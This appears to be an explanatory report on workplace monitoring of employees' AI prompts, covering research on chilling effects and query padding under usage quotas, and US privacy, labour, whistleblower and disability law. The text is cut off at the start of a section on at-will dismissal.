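The wave of lawsuits that many people expected over employers' use of AI hasn't arrived. Wiessner reports two explanations from legal experts. Workers often have little idea how their employer uses AI, and most US workers are bound by agreements that send disputes to confidential arbitration. Even if one worker proved that a system was unfair, colleagues harmed by it might never find out.

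In one of the few AI employment cases to reach open court, job applicants allege that software from Workday, which sells human resources systems, unlawfully screened them out. Workday denies it. Arbitration didn't block the case because the applicants had no arbitration agreements with Workday.

Most American workers are also employed "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason that isn't illegal, usually without having to give one. A manager who disliked something in a worker's prompts could dismiss the worker without mentioning the prompts.

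Workers may also lose out without being dismissed. For example, a manager who learns from a log that a worker asked Copilot to improve a job application to a competitor might give the next promotion to someone else. The worker would have no letter to challenge and no reason to suspect the log. In ABC News' story on workplace surveillance, Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, says that some employers track, rank and score staff in ways that workers can't see. How often this happens with prompts is unknown.

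The public record also covers some countries and workers better than others. Caird's case is well documented because Britain publishes tribunal judgments online, and this one includes the managers' evidence and the exact messages. But some workers haven't been in their jobs long enough to bring an unfair dismissal claim. Lanuszka's employer tried to stop her case on that ground. Other claims end in settlements, which often require both sides to keep quiet.

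Cases also take time. Caird wrote his messages in the autumn of 2024, and the tribunal ruled about a year later. Employers have only recently had access to prompts, so the first rulings about prompts may still be on the way. Chat messages are already routine evidence. The Conversation's *Your WhatsApp messages could get you sacked* describes a study of more than 2,000 British tribunal cases since 2019 that involved WhatsApp.

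Another possibility is that monitoring does workers little harm. Many employers don't read prompts, and those that do may settle most problems with an informal conversation. We can't tell which explanation is right from the shortage of court cases, but employers could show us by publishing how many flags led to an interview, a warning or a dismissal, and how many of those decisions they later reversed.

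## Does being watched change how staff use AI?

Monitoring can change what workers type even if no manager ever reads a prompt. A worker who thinks the company is watching may hold back some questions, move them to an account the company can't see, or send extra prompts to look like a keen user. There is good evidence that staff pad their numbers, from researchers who analysed what staff at a large company in China typed to reach a monthly target for AI queries. It is much less clear whether logging prompts makes staff hold back. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, so the case depends mostly on research into other kinds of monitoring.

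### What would prove that staff hold back

A chilling effect is when people hold back from lawful behaviour because they are, or may be, watched. If a customer service worker stops pasting card numbers into an AI assistant after learning that the employer checks for them, the monitoring has worked as intended. If the worker also stops asking the assistant whether a customer's complaint is justified, that is a chilling effect, because the question broke no rule.

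An employer could test whether monitoring changes how staff use AI by announcing prompt logging in some branches a few months before others. During those months, it could compare how often staff in the two groups asked about sensitive but permitted subjects. Because the comparison would cover the same period for both groups, a new model or a busy season couldn't explain a difference between them.

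Even with this test, the employer couldn't tell from its logs whether workers had stopped asking the missing questions or were asking them on their own phones. Somebody, or some software, would also have to examine prompts that staff wrote before the announcement, when they didn't know about the logging.

### Wikipedia after the 2013 disclosures

The best-known evidence on surveillance and self-censorship comes from Penney's *Chilling Effects*. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a US government online surveillance programme. Penney asked whether people then became less willing to read Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious.

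The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) describes how Penney used a list of terms that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism to find 48 matching articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. To check that readers saw these subjects as sensitive, Penney asked 415 people questions such as whether they would delete their browser history after reading about them.

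Penney then analysed the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the two lines at June 2013. Views dropped immediately by more than 30%. Penney ran the same analysis on all Wikipedia articles to check whether the drop was part of a general decline.

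The Signpost pointed out that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain a slow decline more easily than a sudden one. News events may be a bigger problem, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have led people to read more about terrorism than usual just before the leak. Motherboard found the study convincing but noted that many other things can change what people do online.

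An earlier MIT study found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by 5% after the same disclosures. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, that dip lasted only a few months, whereas Penney's results suggest a longer decline. Both studies found that people held back, but they also differ on how much.

It is hard to say what this means for an office. Workers could be more cautious than Wikipedia readers because their employer knows their name and decides their pay. But many already expect some monitoring on a work computer, and they often need the tool's answers to do their job.

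### Stress and performance under monitoring

Research on electronic monitoring at work is closer to the question, though it mostly covers monitoring of how much people do, how fast, and where. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples of workers and experimental subjects. Monitored people were slightly more stressed (a correlation of 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and slightly less satisfied with their jobs (−0.10). Their performance was no better (−0.01).

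A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people. But Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies, which often last minutes, probably understate the effects in real jobs. They also found signs that performance targets and feedback worsen the effects on stress and satisfaction.

Monitored people were also slightly more likely to behave in ways that harm their employer, such as working less than agreed or wasting its resources (a correlation of 0.09). Workers may take monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate, or employers may monitor more closely where they already have problems. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

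A second meta-analysis reached similar conclusions. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that its 2022 version covered more than 23,000 people and found no link between monitoring and performance, but more stress under every type of monitoring. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), found that workers had better attitudes when employers monitored openly and less invasively. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

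Some studies find benefits from monitoring. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025), a survey of 223 employees in China, linked monitoring to better performance, partly because monitored staff had more confidence in their own abilities. Scientific American describes a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelance platform Upwork. The best performers' productivity fell by nearly 20% when they could switch off the monitoring software but weren't told why. It didn't fall when they were told they had earned the freedom through good work.

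The Upwork result suggests that what managers say about monitoring matters as well as the software, but explanations may not be enough. Siegel, König and Jörg, in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, surveyed 365 blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations and found that monitoring was associated with more stress. Contrary to their expectations, they did not find a weaker link where workers thought the purpose was to help them develop, or where team leaders and works councils gave them a say.

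If these results carry over to prompts, logging would make staff slightly more stressed without improving their output. The stress could be worse than with keystroke counting, because prompts can contain half-formed thoughts. But many workers may hardly notice that their chats are logged, whereas a call-centre timer is always visible.

### Holding back with AI tools

The most direct survey evidence covers concern about privacy but not employer monitoring. For *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), Nirschl, Glas and colleagues surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work. Those more concerned about online privacy tended to use it less often (a correlation of −0.14) and for fewer kinds of task (−0.16).

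These differences are small and don't show that monitoring causes anything. The questions covered attitudes to sharing personal information online in general, so a worker might score high because of advertisers or hackers and have no worries about their employer. The fieldwork took place around the start of 2024, when ChatGPT's enterprise plan was about five months old, so most respondents probably used accounts that their employers couldn't read. Everyone in the sample already used ChatGPT at work, which leaves out anyone whose worries had put them off completely.

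The link between concern and use was statistically significant among the 121 people who knew of no AI policy at their workplace, but not among the 103 who had one. Nirschl and colleagues suggest that people without guidance fall back on their own fears, while a policy gives them a framework for using the tool safely. That is plausible, and staff with a policy did use ChatGPT for more kinds of task. But a result that is significant in one small group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. Employers with a policy may also have been keener on AI to begin with.

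Respondents also knew little about what happens to their data. They correctly judged only 36% of statements about how ChatGPT handles data, and 90% wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymise personal information. If workers understand their employer's logging equally badly, some will hold back when nobody is monitoring them, while others will type freely without realising that their employer stores what they type and can search it.

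People can also hold back part of a question. Nirschl and colleagues describe earlier research, based on real ChatGPT histories and interviews, in which some users anonymised or falsified details before typing them. An employer would welcome this if the details were about customers. But a worker who disguises their own situation, say by calling a health problem "a scheduling issue", may get worse advice, and the change would not appear in usage counts.

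Interviews about Microsoft 365 Copilot suggest that an employer's own tool can make people less cautious. In *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (2025), some staff who had worried about putting confidential information into public AI tools felt reassured by Copilot's internal set-up. Others still took extra precautions against accidental leaks. Both groups seem to have been thinking mainly about where the company's data might end up. An enterprise account helps with that, but it also makes what workers type accessible to their employer.

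#### An experiment on being seen to use AI

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) comes closest to a causal test. Almog hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork for a half-hour job sorting images. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change the answer. A human resources specialist would review the results, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat the job at double pay.

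Workers who were told that the specialist would see only how accurate they were switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. Workers who were told that the specialist would also see how often they changed their answers after seeing the AI's recommendation switched in 26.2% of cases. This second group, who worried about how they looked, were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%.

The effect is striking because Almog had given the workers good reason to ignore appearances. They knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI help. The effect persisted even when workers were told that the specialist knew about their strong track record. Their choices about public feedback suggest that they feared looking unsure of their own judgement.

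The fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate others from the first job, and tied the raters' pay to the accuracy of the person they were eventually paired with. The raters still marked people down for relying on AI. Accepting three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong.

The experiment shows that people use AI less when someone reviewing their work can see how much they rely on it. It doesn't show whether they ask different questions when someone can read their prompts, because the workers typed no prompts and the specialist saw only a number. Office staff also have longer relationships with their managers than freelancers have with a stranger reviewing a half-hour job.

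Workers may also avoid AI for reasons unrelated to monitoring. In a survey of 918 employed Americans by Omni Calculator (2026), 26% said they had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team. Their most common reason was pride in their own work, and few mentioned fear. An employer that saw low usage after announcing prompt logging could easily blame the logging by mistake.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports a Qualtrics survey in which 43% of workers said they would probably or definitely give their employer access to their work messages and emails. The question described a voluntary scheme to find and fix employees' problems, so the answers are weak evidence of how workers would view compulsory logging of prompts.

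### Hiding AI use

Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% had avoided revealing their AI use and 44% had broken their employer's policy. Among 32,352 workers in 47 countries, apparently the employee part of the same survey, about 70% relied on free public tools and 42% on tools from their employer, according to the researchers' account in Fast Company Middle East.

However, employees who use unapproved tools do not always hide them. In an August 2025 Cybernews survey of 1,003 employed Americans, reported by MarketingProfs, 59% said they used AI tools their employer hadn't approved, but 57% said their direct manager knew and supported it. Executives and senior managers were the most likely to use unapproved tools. A whole team may therefore use a tool openly without the security department knowing.

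EisnerAmper's 2025 survey of US desk workers found less openness, with 41% telling their manager or asking permission before using AI. It asked a different question, though, and someone whose manager has already agreed may see no need to ask each time. In the same survey, 28% said they would use AI at work even if their employer banned it.

Bans lead some people to hide their AI use. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports on blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom used AI secretly at companies that prohibited it. They were reluctant to give up the productivity AI gave them, especially because of their disability. One described how hard it is to leave a window, find a colleague's chat message and return while a meeting waits. Another, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to secret use that seemed responsible.

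But people also hide AI use where it is allowed. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 office professionals whose employers had not explicitly banned AI. Participants saw removing the telltale signs of AI from their work as proof of expertise. The researchers also cite evidence that the word "delve" became rarer once people learned that AI systems overused it.

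Hiding AI use harms employers even when no data leaks. In the interviews, people learned how to use AI partly from colleagues, and those who concealed their use had less to share. Monitoring can't replace this learning, because prompt logs go to a compliance team and not to colleagues.

#### Does monitoring push people to personal accounts?

People hide AI use because of bans, fear of looking less competent, and professional pride. They may also use a personal account because they don't have a work one. It is reasonable to suspect that some workers switch to personal accounts because their employer logs the official one, but the evidence for this is weaker.

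Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), based on a survey of more than 2,000 Americans, found that people with a subscription paid for by their employer were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free accounts. Those who paid for their own subscription fell in between. This doesn't prove that providing a subscription changes behaviour, since employers may buy subscriptions for the staff who already use AI most. But it is a reason to check what access staff have before blaming low AI use on monitoring.

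A useful survey would ask only people with work accounts why they also use personal ones, and offer "my employer can read my prompts" as one of several answers. An employer could also compare traffic to personal AI accounts before and after it announced logging, though this comparison would miss anyone who switched to a phone on mobile data.

Nirschl and colleagues argue that employees banned from one tool will probably turn to others that nobody has vetted. If logging had the same effect, staff would enter sensitive text into the consumer services that employers fear most. The company's logs would then contain fewer violations, so the policy would look successful.

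Notices that tell workers they are being monitored could be a good place to study whether monitoring changes how they use AI. Canale and Soulis wrote a default notice for employers that use their detector for unapproved AI agents. It lists the agents on the worker's computer, marks each as approved or not, and asks the worker to accept the company's rules. It also includes the warning "This detection and your acceptance are logged by IT Security." A worker who reads it might remove an unapproved agent, ask for approval or install it on another machine. Employers that use such notices could find out how often each happens.

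### Performing for the counter

When an employer rewards AI use, monitoring can make staff use AI more. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a medical device maker with branches across China, shows how much of that extra use can be worthless.

The company opened an internal AI assistant to its office, sales and research staff on 1 March 2025. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes, instead of 40 to 60 by hand. Even so, only 14.8% of staff had tried it by the end of the month.

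On 31 March, the chief executive's office ordered about 5,000 employees to send the AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the target once got a formal warning, and those who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. The assistant showed each person a running count of their queries.

The order got many people to try the tool. By the end of June, 59.1% had used it at least once, but Gong and colleagues can't say how many would have done so anyway, because the rule took effect at every branch at the same time. The other 41% had never sent a query after three months of compulsory use, despite the threat of a fine.

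Staff who used the tool mostly aimed for 200 queries a month. Of the monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were 220 or less. Staff made many of their queries late in the month. Each working day in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few for 7% to 8%.

The text of the queries was more revealing than the counts. Gong and colleagues classed a query as low quality if it exactly repeated one the same person had sent that month, or if a language model judged it personal or unrelated to work. They found that 31% of queries under the 200 target were low quality. The model's judgements agreed closely with those of human readers on a sample of 1,000 queries. The true share of padding could be higher, because a pointless work question that was reworded each time would pass both tests.

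#### What happened when the target fell

In July, after staff complained that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters sent a memo cutting the target to 100. Some branches took the memo as an order and others as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched at once, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December.

This muddle gave the researchers a natural experiment, since they could compare staff under the two targets in the same month. The branches that switched and those that didn't had similar staff and similar AI use beforehand. In branches that switched:

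- queries fell by about 29 per person per month, or 30% of the average
- about 26 of those 29 were repeated or unrelated to work
- the number of useful queries barely changed, and the small fall of about three could be chance
- monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

The sales result is the most surprising and the least certain. It covers just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, and its margin of error runs from roughly 1% to 13%. The result held when the researchers removed one branch at a time. They suggest salespeople had been wasting time on the quota, particularly at the end of the month, but they can't separate this from other explanations, such as better use of the assistant.

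The lower target didn't end the padding. Staff now clustered at 100, and 18% of queries were still low quality. The study doesn't show whether 100 was the best target, or whether having no target would have been better, because no branch went without one.

The company had the text that would have exposed the padding, but headquarters didn't check it or the usage data before changing the target. Staff complaints were enough for it to make the right decision. An employer that suspects its AI target is too high could start by asking staff.

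#### Leaderboards

Technology workers use the word "tokenmaxxing" for running up AI use to impress an employer. Gong and colleagues note that press reports show it happens but can't show how common it is. The study's 31% figure comes from one company with a fixed target and fines, so it's a poor estimate of the rate elsewhere.

A leaderboard may encourage staff to pad their usage more than a target does, because a worker who reaches a target of 200 queries can stop, while one on a leaderboard can always be overtaken. Claude's analytics include such a ranking. The employees suing Meta allege that it sorted staff by AI adoption, and Meta denies their claims.

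Padding is also more expensive when the employer ranks staff by tokens. A repeated question costs almost nothing, but a worker could run up tokens by giving an AI agent a long task that nobody needs. The employer would pay for those tokens and interpret the high total as enthusiasm.

Almog's freelancers used AI less when someone could see it, and the medical-device staff used it more, probably because the two groups had different ideas about what the watcher wanted. The freelancers feared that relying on AI would look weak, while the medical-device staff knew that not using it would cost them money. An employer that ranks staff by AI use but also lets managers sneer at "AI-written" work could get both reactions, with staff entering many pointless prompts but rarely using AI for the work that matters.

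### Grievances, health and whistleblowing

None of these studies measured whether staff stop asking a workplace AI assistant about a grievance, an illness or company wrongdoing once they know it keeps their prompts. Yet these are the questions workers would have most reason to keep from an employer, and some, such as a request for help with a joint complaint about pay, may be legally protected.

A few findings come close to showing how monitoring affects sensitive uses of AI. Before the target changed, the medical-device study counted about 1.4 queries per person per month, roughly 2% of the total, in which staff chatted, expressed emotions or tested the assistant. That category doesn't separate a worker in distress from one typing "hello". The study of blind and low-vision professionals covers people who used AI for a health-related reason, but they were hiding their use because of a ban.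 Penney's Wikipedia readers are the closest match to a would-be whistleblower, since they seem to have avoided subjects that might draw suspicion, but they had no employer to fear.

Large employers could measure the effect of monitoring without anyone reading individual prompts, by having software count prompts on sensitive topics and report only totals. Suppose 10,000 staff each send 20 prompts a day, and one prompt in 1,000 concerns a grievance, health or wrongdoing. That makes about 4,000 such prompts in a month of 20 working days. If logging cut them by 30%, the fall to 2,800 would be unmistakable. In an office of 20 people, the same percentage fall would be from eight to between five and six, which could easily be chance.

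Staff would ask some of these questions elsewhere. A worker who wants general advice about a health problem can ask a personal chatbot at home and lose little. Someone who suspects fraud in the company's accounts has a harder choice, because a useful answer may depend on the company's documents. They can ask in the tool their employer can search, break the rules by pasting the documents into a personal account, or go without help.

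## What does US law allow?

Private employers in the United States can legally record and read most of what staff type into a company AI assistant. Workers have more protection against what the employer does with that information, especially if a prompt concerns pay, union organising, a disability or a report of wrongdoing.

No general federal privacy law covers employees. The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, applies only to government employers, and even they can still monitor staff extensively. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a police department's review of text messages on an officer's work pager. According to Adem, Mitchell and Pontious in *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring*, the department had a legitimate work reason for the review and had warned staff that it might monitor messages.

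Staff at private companies can sue under state law for invasion of privacy, but they usually have to show that the intrusion was highly offensive. Adem and colleagues discuss two cases that show the limits. In California, an employer escaped liability for hiding a camera in an office, though the court warned that covert or continuous surveillance raises serious concerns. In New Jersey, a worker kept a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails sent to a lawyer from a personal account on a company laptop, because the employer's monitoring policy was ambiguous. A clear policy on monitoring prompts therefore removes much of a worker's case.

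### Interception and stored records

The main federal statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA). Its wiretap provisions ban intercepting the contents of a communication, and another part, the Stored Communications Act, bans unauthorised access to messages stored by a service. "Contents" means the substance of a message, so the wiretap ban largely does not apply to usage analytics that count prompts or tokens.

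#### An enterprise log

Most courts would not treat an employer's search of chats already stored by an AI vendor as interception, because they define interception as capturing a message in transit. The Stored Communications Act allows access that the provider of the service has authorised. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court applied this exception to an insurance company that had searched its own server for an agent's email. An employer using ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude Enterprise searches the vendor's servers instead, with the vendor's agreement.

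The vendor also needs a legal basis for handing over the text. In an earlier stage of *Quon*, an appeals court ruled in 2008 that the pager company had broken the Act by giving transcripts of the officer's messages to the city, which paid for the service but had neither sent nor received the messages. An AI vendor is in a better position if the worker has agreed to the employer's access, so the notices that OpenAI and Anthropic show at account set-up probably help. The Act also lets the paying customer consent when a company stores or processes data for that customer, a description that may fit an AI assistant better than a pager service.

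Copying chats very quickly could still count as interception. In *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), an IRS employee secretly set his supervisor's email to forward every message to him. An appeals court upheld his wiretapping conviction even though the copies came from the mail system. An archive that captures each prompt as it arrives is somewhat similar, so a careful employer would get consent even for a log.

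#### A browser extension

An extension that reads a prompt on its way to ChatGPT is much closer to interception, and the employer needs an exception:

- **Consent.** Under federal law, one party's consent is enough, unless the purpose of the interception is a crime or another legal wrong. Employers usually get it by telling staff about the monitoring and having them acknowledge the policy. In *Deal v. Spears* (1992), shop owners had told an employee only that they might monitor calls, and an appeals court found that she hadn't consented to the recording.
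- **Ordinary course of business.** Congress wrote this exception around telephone equipment, so it suits a recorded customer service line better than a browser extension. Even on the phone it has limits. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), an appeals court said that an employer monitoring sales calls could listen to a personal call only long enough to find out that it was personal.
- **Provider.** A company that provides a communication service may intercept messages when this is necessary to run the service or protect its own rights or property. An employer could plausibly rely on this for its own email system. It is a weaker argument for a worker's personal ChatGPT account, because OpenAI provides that service.

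Consent is therefore the safest basis for the extension. Some states, including California, require every party to a confidential communication to consent, and courts there are still deciding how old wiretapping laws apply to chats with software.

The law is less clear if the software captures a draft that the worker deletes before sending. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal judge in California ruled that a device recording keystrokes between a keyboard and a computer had not intercepted an electronic communication under the federal Wiretap Act, because the signals had not travelled over a system that affected interstate commerce. Other judges have read the Act more broadly.

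An employer that gets this wrong can owe each worker $10,000 or more in damages.

#### A personal account on a work laptop

The employer can usually capture what a worker types into a personal account on a work laptop if the worker has consented to monitoring of the device. That consent doesn't necessarily allow the employer to log in to the account and read old chats, even if the browser has saved the password. Gelman and colleagues report that in *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp*, a New York federal court found that an employer had violated the Stored Communications Act by accessing an employee's personal email accounts without authorisation, and barred it from using the emails in the lawsuit. The employer had opened one of the accounts with login details saved on a company computer.

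Illinois, New York and Maine also restrict employers from demanding access to workers' personal accounts, according to Gelman and colleagues. These laws don't stop employers from monitoring their own equipment.

### Pay complaints and union leaflets

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Such action is called protected concerted activity. The Act doesn't cover supervisors, independent contractors, farm workers or most government employees. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) decides cases under it, but only its General Counsel, who acts as prosecutor, can bring them.

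A worker who asks Copilot to draft a leaflet calling colleagues to a union meeting is very probably protected, because the National Labor Relations Board's definition of concerted activity includes preparing for group action. A worker who asks for help with their own pay rise, and has spoken to nobody about it, is probably not protected. Many prompts will be hard to classify, because people often ask an assistant about a grievance before deciding whether to involve anyone else. The Board doesn't seem to have ruled on a worker's prompt yet.

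One way an employer could break the law is by spying on protected activity, or giving workers the impression that it is doing so. An employer that happens to see a union leaflet in an archive of all prompts has a reasonable defence. Its defence would be much weaker if it searched the archive for "union" after hearing rumours of a union campaign, or turned on prompt logging because of those rumours. A manager who tells a worker "I saw you were working on a leaflet" may create an unlawful impression of surveillance.

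Monitoring can also affect discipline cases under the National Labor Relations Act. Under the National Labor Relations Board's test in *Wright Line* (1980), the Board's General Counsel has to show that protected activity was a motivating factor in the discipline, which normally means proving that the employer knew about the activity. The employer can then defend itself by showing that it would have taken the same action anyway. Prompt logs make knowledge easier to prove, because the system may record when a reviewer opened, for example, a union leaflet that an employee drafted with the tool. An employer that doesn't collect such prompts can more easily say that it didn't know.

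The third is selective enforcement. Employers can generally reserve their AI tools for work. Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* reports that the Board upheld a Tesla rule restricting the use of its technology at a New York plant where employees were organising. The decision, dated 28 October 2026 on the NLRB's *Tesla, Inc* case page, applied a 2019 ruling, probably *Caesars Entertainment*, that employees generally have no right to use their employer's email and other IT systems for organising. But an employer runs a legal risk if it lets staff plan holidays in Copilot and punishes only the person who wrote an organising leaflet there.

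### Which AI rules are lawful?

A written AI policy can break the law even if the employer never enforces it. Baisden, Primm and Veneman (2026), in *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent*, explain the current test, from the Board's 2023 decision in *Stericycle*:

1. The General Counsel has to prove that the rule has a reasonable tendency to chill employees from using their rights.
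2. If so, the Board presumes that the rule is unlawful.
3. The employer can rebut this by showing that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial business interest that a narrower rule couldn't serve.

The National Labor Relations Board reads a work rule from the viewpoint of a worker who depends on the job and is thinking of doing something the National Labor Relations Act protects. A ban on entering customers' card numbers into AI tools should pass easily. A ban on entering "negative comments about the company or its managers" probably wouldn't, since it could discourage someone from drafting a complaint with colleagues, and the employer could protect its secrets with a narrower rule. An announcement that the employer will read every prompt is harder to judge. It may well discourage workers from protected activity, but the Board would first have to treat it as a work rule, and the employer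 would cite security.

Under the *Boeing* test, which applied before *Stericycle*, the Board weighed a rule's effect on workers' rights against the employer's reasons, with no presumption for either side. One of the test's three categories covered rules that were always unlawful, and the standard example was a ban on discussing wages with colleagues. So an AI policy that lists "salaries" as confidential, with no exception for workers' own pay, is risky under either test.

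#### The 2022 monitoring memo

In October 2022, Jennifer Abruzzo, then General Counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, proposed a test for electronic monitoring. An employer would have been presumed to break the law if its surveillance and management practices, taken together, would tend to keep a reasonable worker from protected activity. Even an employer with a strong enough business need would normally have had to tell workers what technology it used, why, and what it did with the information.

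If applied to prompts, the proposal would have required many employers to explain their logging. Acting General Counsel William Cowen withdrew the memo in February 2025. The withdrawal had limited effect because the Board had never adopted the proposal, and the older rules on spying and retaliation stayed in place. But workers lost the prospect of a general right under federal labour law to know how their employer watches them.

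#### The Board in late 2026

The Board regained a quorum in January 2026, when two new members joined (NLRB, *James Murphy and Scott Mayer Sworn in as Board Members*, 2026). In August, the Senate confirmed James Macy, a Republican who had represented employers for four decades, and gave David Prouty, the only Democrat, a second term (Wiessner, *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*, 2026). Republicans now hold three of the five seats, and one is vacant.

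The third Republican vote matters because, by custom, the Board overturns precedent only with three members in favour, according to Taft's *NLRB Inches Closer to Full Strength*. On 26 August the present General Counsel, Crystal Carey, published a list of precedents to revisit. Her *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) asks the Board to overturn *Stericycle* in a case against Honeywell, but tells regional offices to keep applying existing law in the meantime. The Board doesn't appear to have ruled on that request by early December 2026. Fisher Phillips' *Steps for Employers After NLRB General Counsel's New Guidance on Work Rules* (2026) expects the Board to take up *Stericycle* over the next few years, and notes that regional offices have been encouraged to focus on clear cases instead of borderline rules.

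The NLRB's new majority has already reversed one precedent, scrapping in September a set of tests that had given workers leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The change probably makes it easier to discipline a worker who fills a draft group complaint with insults about a manager, expecting the assistant to tone them down. The worker would have a good but untested argument, since the insults would have reached only the software and the reviewer.

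### Autofit and the right to discuss pay

The Board has continued to protect talking about pay through changes of majority. A recent case on pay talk involves ChatGPT, though it was the employer who used it. Steckler (2026), in *Autofit Inc*, ruled on the dismissal of Daniela Melendez, an administrative assistant at a Texas car parts company. A few days after Melendez started, a colleague asked what she earned, and she said $22 an hour. The colleague took Melendez's job advert to a manager and asked for the same pay. Autofit refused, and dismissed Melendez 16 days later, according to Above the Law's *Judge Rejects ‘ChatGPT Wrote My Confession’ Defense*.

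When Melendez claimed unemployment benefits, Autofit had to explain the dismissal to a state agency. The company wrote that she had "shared pay details with colleagues" despite instructions to keep sensitive information confidential. It later said this meant other people's sales commissions. At trial, the employee who had written the explanation testified that she had used the free version of ChatGPT to make it sound professional and couldn't remember whether she had read the result thoroughly.

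Steckler didn't believe ChatGPT had added the reference to pay without help, and pointed out that the employee could have removed it. Autofit also argued that Melendez had stolen commissions and fitted in badly, but the judge found the dismissal illegal and ordered the company to reinstate her with back pay. The decision, dated 10 August 2026, is still before the Board. A judge's ruling doesn't bind other cases unless the Board adopts it, according to the NLRB's *Administrative Law Judge Decisions*.

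The case is a useful comparison for prompt monitoring because the pay conversation was so ordinary. Two colleagues with no union or campaign compared wages, and one asked for more. If Melendez had asked Copilot to help her colleague write the request, and Autofit had dismissed Melendez after reading the prompt in a log, the argument for protection would have been much the same.

The current officials haven't abandoned such cases. In May 2026, Carey's office took to trial a complaint against the retailer Go-Mart over alleged threats and questioning about wage discussions (Ramirez, *Go-Mart, Inc*). In August, the Board found that a Smoothie King operator had unlawfully banned staff from discussing pay (NLRB weekly summary, 2026). The operator hadn't answered the complaint, so the ruling is weak evidence of how the Board would treat a contested case.

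### Reports of wrongdoing

Rule 21F-17 of the SEC, the US securities regulator, bars anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign statements that they could face discipline for discussing the interviews without the legal department's permission. The company paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of nobody who had kept quiet because of the statements.

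An AI policy would raise the same problem if, for example, it banned workers from sharing anything they learn through the company's assistant with "any outside party" and made no exception for regulators. Ordinary logging probably doesn't break the rule, even if it frightens some people out of drafting a report in Copilot. Much would depend on what the employer did with the draft. If a reviewer passed it to the manager it accused, and the manager threatened the worker, the SEC could well see an attempt to impede the report.

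Workers have weaker whistleblower protection before they report anything. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor or certain others. The Dodd-Frank Act offers stronger remedies, but only to people who have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Someone who has only typed "does this invoice look fraudulent?" into an AI assistant has arguably reported to nobody. They could argue that their employer punished them because it expected a report, but that case is harder to win than one with a dated letter to the SEC.

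Pasting the evidence into a personal chatbot is even riskier. Federal trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but a chatbot is not an official or a lawyer.

### Health and disability

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer with at least 15 staff can ask employees about a disability only if the question is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It must keep the answers in separate, confidential files.

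The Americans with Disabilities Act doesn't clearly cover a health problem that an employer finds in a prompt, because the employer didn't ask about it. In *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial* (2012), a manager emailed an absent worker to find out where he was, and the worker replied that he had migraines. An appeals court held that the confidentiality duty didn't apply because the email wasn't a medical inquiry. An employer would probably make the same argument about a health question that turned up in a search for leaked data. The argument would be weaker if the employer had set its software to look for health topics, as with the self-harm detector in Microsoft's tools, because that begins to look like a medical inquiry. Nobody seems to have tested this point in court.

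An employer can't dismiss someone because of a disability if they can do the job with reasonable adjustments, however it learned of the disability. It also can't punish them for asking for an adjustment, so a manager who reads a worker's draft request in Copilot and marks them down for it takes a serious legal risk. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally doesn't cover the employment records an employer holds.

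### At-will dismissal

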